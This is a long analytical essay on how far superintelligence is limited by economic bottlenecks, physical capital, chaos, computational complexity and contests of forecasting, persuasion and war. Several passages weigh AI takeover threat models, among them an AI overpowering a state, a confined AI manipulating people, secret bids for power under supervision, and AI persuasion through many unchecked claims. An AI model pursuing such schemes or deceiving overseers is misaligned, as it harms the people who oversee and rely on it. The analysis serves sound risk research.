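If people still do half the tasks in research, an AI that is a hundred times as cost-effective as people speeds up research by a factor of 3.3, and an infinitely cost-effective AI speeds it up only a little more. Research speeds up far more when AI takes over more tasks than when it gets better at the tasks it already does.

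The limit of 4 comes from two doublings. When half the tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half, which doubles their output. The free tasks also no longer limit total output, so the harmonic mean doubles again. With 90% of tasks free, both factors are 10, so the limit is 100.

This assumes that the laboratory can hire more people and equipment at the same price. One laboratory can, and Jones points out that research is only around 3% of the economy. But if every laboratory tried to expand at once, there might be no more technicians to hire. If the amount of human work were completely fixed, only one of the two factors would remain, and the limits would be 2 and 10 instead of 4 and 100.

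Jones's own examples agree with the formula, though they use a different starting point. He assumes that machines already do half the tasks and account for a third of spending. At θ = −1, that implies C = 4, where research is already about 1.78 times as fast as at C = 1. From there, infinitely productive machines would raise the rate of progress by a factor of 2.25 (the formula's limit of 4 divided by 1.78). If machines also took over 90% of the remaining human tasks, people would do 5% of all tasks and progress could be up to 225 times as fast (the limit of 400 divided by 1.78).

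Even these figures overstate AI's effect, because Jones counts microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as machines. If AI does only half of what machines now do, infinite intelligence raises the rate of progress by just 44%. For progress to become ten times as fast, Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI, AI would have to take over roughly half of the tasks that people now do at θ = −1, however intelligent it was. Amodei's tenfold acceleration of biology therefore requires his AI to run most of the research process. He does imagine this, describing a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs robots or human assistants.

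These limits depend heavily on θ. If it were −0.5, the limits for 50% and 90% automation would be 8 and 1,000 instead of 4 and 100. At −2, they would be about 2.8 and 32. Jones relies on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about −1, with θ below zero in all of them. That study measured what happens when the people on a team differ, not when machines become vastly better at some tasks. Jones also gives a more direct example, that computers do in a minute calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

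The history of computers suggests that superhuman skill at a few tasks isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about a machine that could take over nearly all the tasks, including finding ways around the slow ones. Jones expects AI to help some fields much more than others. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could speed them up enormously, while drug development and particle physics might gain only modestly.

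Jones argues that bottlenecks slow progress both within each field and across the economy, because the slowest sectors hold back overall growth. But an AI trying to overpower a state wouldn't need to speed up the whole economy. It could concentrate on the field with the fewest slow steps, where a single breakthrough might be enough.

### Physical capital as a brake

Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, apply similar reasoning to the economy as a whole. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I. Driving a truck, performing surgery and teaching in a classroom are physical in this sense, however much thought they take, because somebody has to be there. Total output is

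$$Y=\left[\tau P^{\rho}+(1-\tau)I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where τ is the weight of the physical part and ρ plays the same role as θ in Jones's model. If ρ is below zero, the two parts are complements, and output levels off as I grows without limit:

$$Y\to\tau^{1/\rho}P$$

For example, suppose that both parts start at 1 and have equal weight. Kording and Marinescu's baseline elasticity of 0.6, which measures how easily one part can replace the other, implies that ρ is about −0.67. Even infinite intelligence would then multiply output by only about 2.8.

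In their account, intelligence is growing much faster than the physical resources it has to work with. The price of a given AI task halves about every six months, whereas the US capital stock has grown by 3.4% a year since 1987, doubling about every 21 years. Industrial robots have become cheaper more gradually, from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 now, and the decline is slowing. So AI should soon be abundant while trucks, buildings and robots remain scarce.

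Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between physical and virtual products. Kording and Marinescu take their value from estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. If physical and virtual products were good substitutes instead (ρ above zero), more AI could raise output without limit. A patient who accepts advice from an app instead of visiting a clinic moves the economy slightly in that direction, but food has no virtual substitute.

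They also cite a long-running study of gifted children, in which those with IQs above 140 did reasonably well in life but not spectacularly. The study had tested and rejected two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low. This is decent evidence that a few extra IQ points don't guarantee success. It is little evidence about minds far outside the human range, just as comparing the fastest human runners would be little evidence about how useful cars are.

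### Robots that build robots

Output in this model levels off at a multiple of P, so AI could raise the ceiling by helping to raise P. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, describes how physical industry might take off after AI had automated thinking.

At first, AI would direct human workers. A person getting expert advice through an earpiece might do skilled manual work she had never trained for. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that individual workers would become about twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and the number of manual workers would double. Together these would multiply output by 12, rounded to 10, within a few years. In Kording and Marinescu's model, too, automation tends to push workers out of intelligence jobs and into physical ones.

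Robots would then replace the human workers and build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that with current physical technology and full automation of thinking, the robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. A million robots doubling every year would become eight billion in 13 years. With annual doubling, the stock of physical equipment would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, compared with about 40% at the recent growth rate of American capital. In a later stage, very small machines would build things almost atom by atom, though this depends on technology that doesn't exist.

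AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar doubling time by a different method. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate that a fully automated economy could reproduce itself in about a year, compared with a few decades now. The estimate is better than a guess because the tables describe real industries. But it depends on robots that can do all the physical work cheaply, and the article argues that building them would be relatively straightforward once AI could do the thinking. Kording and Marinescu's price data make that look optimistic, although those prices come from a period when people designed the robots.

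In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times that eventually fall to a week, and the limits that natural resources would set. They also ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether authoritarian states might have an advantage. A government that can clear land and build power stations without long planning disputes could expand its industry faster, even if it had been slower to develop the AI.

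If annual doubling is possible, physical bottlenecks would delay growth by some years rather than limit it permanently. That delay could still matter a great deal, because a robot economy would be far harder to hide than copies of a program. Factories need land, electricity and permission, and they are visible from satellites. In its early years, a robot economy would also depend on human workers, who could refuse to work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a broader review of the arguments, considers nine objections to very rapid growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that nobody should be highly confident, partly because of open questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks.

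### AI research that speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion could avoid much of this delay because software doesn't need its own factories. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats an explosion as one form of recursive self-improvement. In other forms, people still do most of the work, or the gains soon taper off.

Jones's equation can be adapted to show what separates an explosion from a fizzle. Let Z now be the productivity of AI itself, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed budget. The bracket in the equation then grows in proportion to Z, so

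$$\dot Z\propto Z^{1+\varphi}$$

Progress is faster than exponential if φ is above zero, exponential if φ is zero, and slower than exponential if φ is below zero. Jones cites evidence that φ is less than 1 for economic growth and computer chips, but this leaves open whether it is above zero in AI research.

If people or slow experiments keep a fixed share of the tasks, the bracket eventually stops growing however good AI becomes, and with φ below 1 the growth rate declines. That decline may come only after a very large speed-up, even though it seems to favour the sceptics. According to the table above, if AI did 99% of the tasks, research could still speed up by a factor of 10,000, or by a factor of 100 if the remaining human work could not expand.

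AI research also depends on physical resources. Its experiments use scarce computing power, and adding more requires chips, power stations and buildings. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case against the singularity hypothesis lists such bottlenecks along with physical and financial constraints. It also cites a finding by Neil Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains. But steady gains on a test could still make AI much more powerful if passing some threshold let it take over a new group of tasks.

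In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet argues that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. He claims that science advances at a roughly linear rate even though the number of scientists grows exponentially and their tools keep improving. If AI research behaves the same way, adding more AI researchers may only keep progress steady. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect on the rest of science will be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will become the limit.

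The historical pattern is a serious argument, but an AI workforce could grow much faster than the human one did. A lot depends on what share of the work AI can do. At OpenAI, human labour is still a substantial bottleneck, since agents often can't finish a few hours' research on their own.

### Measured effects so far

Studies of AI at work show large gains on particular tasks and much smaller ones overall. Kording and Marinescu cite experiments in which AI raised productivity by 15% to 56% in certain jobs. A study using Danish administrative data found that workers with chatbots saved about 3% of their time. In a nationally representative American survey from late 2024, users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% averaged across all workers. Kording and Marinescu see these results as consistent with saturation. The results are only weak evidence for saturation, however,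 because they would be equally consistent with early models being weak and people not yet having learned to use them.

Software is a better test because it has few physical steps. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Bottlenecks would explain the gap. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else changes. Each release then takes about 77% as long as before, so 30% more releases fit in the same time. The 36% is chosen to fit the results and isn't a measurement, but it shows that most of the gain can disappear even when coding takes more than a third of the time.

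Deciding what to build, checking the code or getting colleagues to agree could account for the missing gains, and none of these is physical work. That counts against the view that cognitive fields will speed up enormously as soon as AI is good at their most visible task. But a far stronger system might do the checking and planning as well, which would raise what Jones calls γ, the share of tasks that machines do. A study of tools that mainly speed up coding can't show what would happen then.

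Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models from mid-2025 would help novices with laboratory work. The models brought no significant gain on the main measure. Because chance decided who got them, differences in talent or motivation are unlikely to explain the result. This fits Kelly's point that a beginner needs steady hands and practice to do an experiment, as well as knowing what to do.

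The models may have had some effect even though the trial's result wasn't statistically significant. The trial also tested beginners using mid-2025 models, which newer ones have since surpassed. A superintelligence could hire experienced technicians, send instructions to a commercial laboratory or control robots, and it might notice from a video that someone was holding the pipette wrongly. A trial of these older models can't show whether better advice could replace months of practice.

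## What can no intelligence predict or compute?

AI might shorten the delays of physical work by doing more of the tasks itself. Other limits would apply to any intelligence, no matter how fast it thought or how many factories it owned. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of these limits.

No signal can travel faster than light, so an AI on Mars could not answer a question from Earth in less than about six minutes. Experiments that nobody can simulate well enough have to run in real time, so finding out what a drug does over ten years of use takes ten years. Manipulating matter takes energy, and the minimum needed to melt a tonne of steel is the same however intelligent the furnace's operator is. Observation is never complete, and no amount of thought will reveal the top card of a well-shuffled pack. Computational complexity is also a limit, because the work needed to solve some problems,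 such as finding the shortest route through a list of towns, grows explosively with their size. Logic rules out some general methods altogether, such as a single procedure that can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop. Physicists are exploring how even ordinary physical systems put hard limits on prediction, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025).

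The limits on observation and computation most directly affect how much power an AI could have, because an AI that can't foresee the results of its actions might struggle to control anything. Gaps in observation reduce the accuracy of predictions most in chaotic systems, where small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, works through a simple case. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, sit in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with gaps L of 5 cm between them. A ball bounces between the disks without losing speed.

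Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different places, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The directions differ by an angle of at least d/R, and bouncing doubles the difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five, and after N bounces it is

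$$d_N\ge\left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N d_0=5^N d_0$$

Suppose somebody knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Twelve bounces multiply this uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of the next disk could miss it completely.

Better measurement helps remarkably little. If someone measures the start k times more precisely, the number of extra bounces she can predict is

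$$\Delta N=\frac{\ln k}{\ln 5}$$

For k = 100 this comes to 2.9, so measuring a hundred times more precisely adds only about three predictable bounces. A person who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and would need a million times the precision to predict 12.

Heninger argues that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit looks too strict, because the uncertainty principle allows much finer precision for an object as heavy as a pinball. But even a millionfold improvement on that limit would only extend the forecast from 12 bounces to about 20.

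### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather may be even harder to forecast. In pinball, every hundredfold gain in precision extends the forecast by another three bounces, so perfect precision would allow an unlimited forecast. In the atmosphere, small swirls of air change faster than large ones, and smaller errors grow faster. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect. For example, if each tenfold improvement in measurement added half as many days to the forecast as the one before, infinitely many improvements would together add only twice as many days as the first.

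Meteorologists have long put the limit on weather prediction at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. They also cite a 2019 estimate that starting errors ten times smaller than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that detailed simulations currently do worse than guesses based on historical averages after about 10 days.

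Vonich and Hakim doubt the two-week limit on weather forecasting. Using GraphCast, an AI weather model, they adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts best matched the weather that followed. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average. A smaller set of forecasts, tuned to match a longer period of weather, kept some skill for 33 days. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the later weather. The adjusted starting conditions also cut the four-day error of a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, but only by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so part of the gain probably came from cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes.

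*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI weather models also struggle to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. When they ran a version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time, something like the butterfly effect appeared, but useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the version that advances a day at a time. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may disturb large-scale weather less than meteorologists thought. They could be right, but their evidence is weak because it comes from tuning a smooth model to a known outcome. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than the pinball calculation, though nobody has yet beaten the limit by much in a real forecast.

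### Hard problems and good-enough answers

A delivery driver who wants the shortest round trip through 60 towns has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ routes to choose from, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods avoid checking every route, but every known method that guarantees the shortest one can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of towns. Whether a fast method exists is the question of whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that none does, but nobody has proved it.

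Complexity theorists usually classify a problem by its worst case, the hardest input of a given size. A problem can count as hard because every fast method fails on some inputs, even if most inputs are easy. The layout of real towns is rarely the worst case, and mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. A route 2% longer than the shortest is also good enough for the driver, and quick methods usually find one. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computing than the worst case would require.

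Encryption is an important exception. Its designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, and an almost correct key is useless. So a superintelligence might be unable to break a good code, though it could still steal the key or talk someone into handing it over.

Beliefs about which problems are hard can also be wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used but unproven assumption that the worst-case time to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Even a correct refutation would leave open whether P equals NP.

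### From weak forecasts to weak control

Some writers conclude from these limits that a superintelligence would be little better than people at steering the future. The conference paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) makes this case most directly. It treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan accordingly, and argues that enormous gains in knowledge extend forecasts only modestly. In one example, a simple chaotic equation describes an object's position. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely extends the forecast from 49 seconds to 74. On this view, people could keep up with superintelligent machines by using tools of their own.

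The paper also tests a chess program, Stockfish, on 100 positions from the middle of games. Once the program was searching about half a million positions per move, doubling the search changed its choice only about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence that chess leaves little room for better play, because the test compared Stockfish only with itself searching deeper. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, a program built on a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. It also acknowledges that a player who finds a better move than the opponent just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games.

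AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses a related argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who think that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones because nobody can predict the distant future in detail. As evidence they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, a human chief executive with AI advisers might run a company as well as a superintelligence could. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, because people do many things badly that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. The Swedish data might also mean only that chief executives need charisma as well as intelligence, and that few people have a lot of both.

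Chaos rules out some of the wilder stories about AI, because no intelligence could predict every event they depend on. In one that AI Impacts calls ridiculous, a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in her next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with the AI controlling nanofactories.

The human brain may be chaotic too. AI Impacts reports that where neurons behave chaotically, their activity typically becomes unpredictable in less than a second. An AI might therefore be unable to manipulate someone by testing thousands of remarks on an exact simulation of her brain. But AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls it "clearly false" that people are unpredictable in every way, and con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains.

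### Steering without a long forecast

An AI in that story would have to make one remark and then wait, but an agent that can keep watching and correcting needs much less foresight. Suppose a pinball player can nudge the ball after every bounce, to within a millimetre of where she wants it. The next bounce multiplies her error by roughly five, and then she corrects it again, so the ball is never more than about 5 mm off course, however many times it bounces. A forecaster who knows the starting position to the width of an atom, but can't touch the ball, can no longer predict its path after 12 bounces.

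A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. Its example is fusion reactors, where the plasma is extremely chaotic but fairly simple control systems can contain it because they react so quickly. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds the example of a double pendulum, which can swing chaotically but stands upright if someone vibrates it fast enough.

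Real pinball players mostly avoid the chaos. Heninger says professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to the flippers. Yet he also claims that people who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. The professionals are a good counterexample. A reviewer in the LessWrong discussion quotes the writer Gwern as saying that they can play for days without losing a ball, and that fatigue is their main limit. Heninger's calculation shows how long anyone can predict a ball's path among the disks, but not how many points a player can score.

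Plans can also be robust to chaotic events. For example, nobody can predict months ahead where a hurricane will strike. One suggestion in the long comment is to change tax and insurance rules so that fewer people build holiday homes on exposed coasts, which reduces the damage wherever the storm lands. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when individual events are not, and a policy like this needs only the statistics. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter expects an AI asked for plans to choose ones that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

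However, steering requires the ability to observe and act, just as a pinball player has to see the ball and be free to touch it. An AI under close supervision might not be able to do either freely. A secret bid for power also leaves little room for trial and error. Human institutions can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If an inspector rolls dice each morning to decide which data centre to visit, even a superintelligent AI can't predict the choice a week in advance.

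### How far below the limits are people?

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if chaos made effective planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would be impossible for people too. To show that a superintelligence would do little better than people, one would also have to show that people have already found most of the predictable patterns in the world. Nobody has shown this, and the share already found probably differs from one field to another.

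Weather forecasting gives some reason to doubt claims about what can't be predicted. Researchers once estimated that learning to forecast from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, assuming that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely resembled today. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the new models succeed largely because they learn how small motions affect large ones on average, without tracking the small ones. The butterfly effect remains, but the models use regularities that few people expected to be usable.

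One participant in the pinball discussion observed that an AI trying to overpower people would only have to beat them, not overcome the limits of physics. Another had argued that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. That is a fair point about an AI that starts with no money, machinery or allies. The reply was that people are giving AI systems as many resources as they can.

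AI Impacts also gives three reasons why its argument might be weaker than it appears. Many systems that people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove whether they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant to their goals. They can also sometimes control which of several chaotic patterns a system follows. For example, AI Impacts thinks people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, provided they adjust what they do every day. It expects truly unpredictable systems to be rarer than chaotic ones.

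Genewein and colleagues similarly warn that their list of limits doesn't easily show whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. A cure for ageing would break no known law of physics, and some animals live much longer than people. But nobody can observe a living body completely or simulate it accurately, and nobody knows how much of its behaviour one would have to predict to keep repairing it.

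## Does superior intelligence win contests of forecasting, persuasion and war?

Human opponents, unlike pinballs and the weather, watch what an AI does and change their plans, so predicting the world better than they do may not be enough to beat them.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI won't beat people by much in some of the contests that worry people most. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. Like Henrich, they attribute humanity's power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to individual brains. They see AI as another tool, so they think it should be compared with people who are using AI.

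They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where a human partner now adds almost nothing, but they think few real tasks reward fast calculation as chess does. They argue that in many other fields, trained people are already close to the limit and most of the remaining mistakes come from chance ("irreducible error"). For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple software.

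This claim is easier to check than most claims about superintelligence. However, the word "meaningfully" is somewhat imprecise, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience.

### A human chief executive with AI engineers

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make a case against AI strategists that goes beyond chaos. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one staffed entirely by AI. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, so the human executive can use an AI's design without trusting the AI. But a ten-year strategy too intricate to explain would work only if the board followed it blindly the whole time.

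They also doubt that current training methods would produce a great strategist. Suppose an AI gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of avoiding a dead end. Its chance of ever reaching the reward is

$$p^{H}$$

At p = 0.99, the probability is 37% for 100 steps but 0.004% for 1,000, so the AI would almost never find out what works.

One reader replied that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. That standard is too strict, because the AI would also have to find the strategy and recognise that it works. The training argument has a bigger gap, because chief executives don't learn strategy by running a thousand companies. They learn it from shorter tasks, mentors and the histories of other firms, and an AI could presumably do the same.

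The human-led firm may also be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that a person who has to approve every decision will usually either approve them without proper checks or lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which leave people in charge without delaying each decision. These could work well if the people's AI tools are nearly as good as the opposing system and actually serve those people's interests.

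### Forecasting tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the best AI bots. The bots lost by an average of 11.3 points a question in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses. They had nearly caught up by 2026, when they lost by 1.25 points in the spring and 0.26 in the summer, which is far too little to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten Pros still scored higher than every individual bot.

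In September 2026, an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems' scores on ForecastBench, a separate test, are statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

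Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores in this comparison date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a stake in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that the bots copy betting markets. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

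In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, demonstrably beat the market prices they could see. This could be because the remaining errors were mostly chance, or because some forecasters had a small advantage that the test had too few questions to detect.

On elections, the best people may still be able to improve on the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 American races on the day before the vote, using the Brier score. For n events with forecast probabilities p and outcomes o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the score is

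$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

and lower is better. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the betting site Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. Sixteen races on one night are closer to one test than to sixteen, however. The superforecasters gave several Democrats better odds than the market did, so a good night for Democrats would have favoured their forecasts in many states at once. The comparison also didn't include an AI.

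*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified, because AI has roughly matched trained people but hasn't clearly passed them. But this only weakly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI should reach the level of trained people whether it then stops improving, as expected if people are already near the limit, or continues past them.

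There is some reason to think that people haven't reached the limit of forecasting skill. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Since skill makes that much difference among people, it would be a coincidence if the best of them had reached the longest range possible. But human forecasters can use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

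To choose between plans, an AI also has to judge how the future would differ under each one, and forecasting tournaments seldom include such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports forecasting researchers' view that AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

AI's clearest advantage in forecasting is speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week. The author works with an AI forecasting company. A ministry that could get expert forecasts on ten thousand questions a day would have an advantage over its rivals even if no forecast was better than a good human team's.

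### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

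The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the policy positions, could spend paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

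| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

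The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

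This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because at human speed the AI was only about as persuasive as a coached champion. But they argued that speed is irrelevant to most real tasks, and in these conversations it was decisive. An AI that can produce seven claims in the time a person takes to type one doesn't need deeper insight into people to out-argue them.

The effects had mostly faded by a follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that people talk to every day might renew its effect with each conversation, but nobody has tested that.

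In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why such a test wouldn't refute them. Discussing an earlier study in which an AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus, they pointed out that people often donate to charity willingly. Giving a pound to Save the Children is hardly against anyone's interests. Trying to talk people out of their savings, or a guard into opening a door, would be a fairer test but hard to run ethically. The participants were also volunteers who talked to strangers by text, so the results may not apply to a general whose trusted colleagues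 are in the room. The half of the prediction about persuasion that matters most for control therefore remains untested.

Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI could manipulate people much better than other people do. They point out that an adult's greater intelligence is not much help in getting a toy from a child or a bone from a dog. But parents do get the toy, often by offering something else, and fraud victims act against their own interests while believing they are serving them. An AI that couldn't make people ignore their interests might still pay them or mislead them about what those interests are.

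### Opponents who toss a coin

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Weisiger (2025), a political scientist, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the first country to use a generally capable AI in war would gain real advantages, but much smaller ones than people expect, partly because enemies learn to be unpredictable.

The simplest model of this is a game called matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose an AI is trying to match, and shows heads with probability p while its opponent shows heads with probability q. The AI wins with probability

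$$W=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

If q is one half, W is also one half, whatever p is. A perfect player therefore wins only half the time against someone who tosses a fair coin and keeps the result hidden. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, an AI that notices can win 60% of the rounds by always showing heads. People who try to choose randomly without a coin tend to fall into patterns, which simple machines at Bell Labs exploited in the 1950s, but they can avoid this by rolling dice.

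War differs from matching pennies in that each side can change what happens after the choices are made. Imagine that an attacker picks one of two roads and the defender can guard only one. An attack on the unguarded road always succeeds, and an attack on the guarded road succeeds with probability g. If both sides choose at random, the attacker's chance of success is

$$\frac{1+g}{2}$$

With g = 0 this is 50%, as in matching pennies. If better weapons raise g to 0.8, it is 90%, even though the defender is no more predictable. Randomising stops an opponent from outguessing you, but it doesn't help much if the opponent has far better weapons.

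Weisiger gives several reasons to think that AI wouldn't raise g very far or for long. Successful surprises have usually been gambles. The German plan to conquer France in 1940 could have ended with the attacking army surrounded if Allied generals had reacted faster. An AI could have found the best gamble, but it would still have been risky. Armies also copy and counter each other's innovations. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming equipment and plain netting. Any weapon that works well becomes the enemy's main target, so the side that relies on it needs factories to replace its losses.

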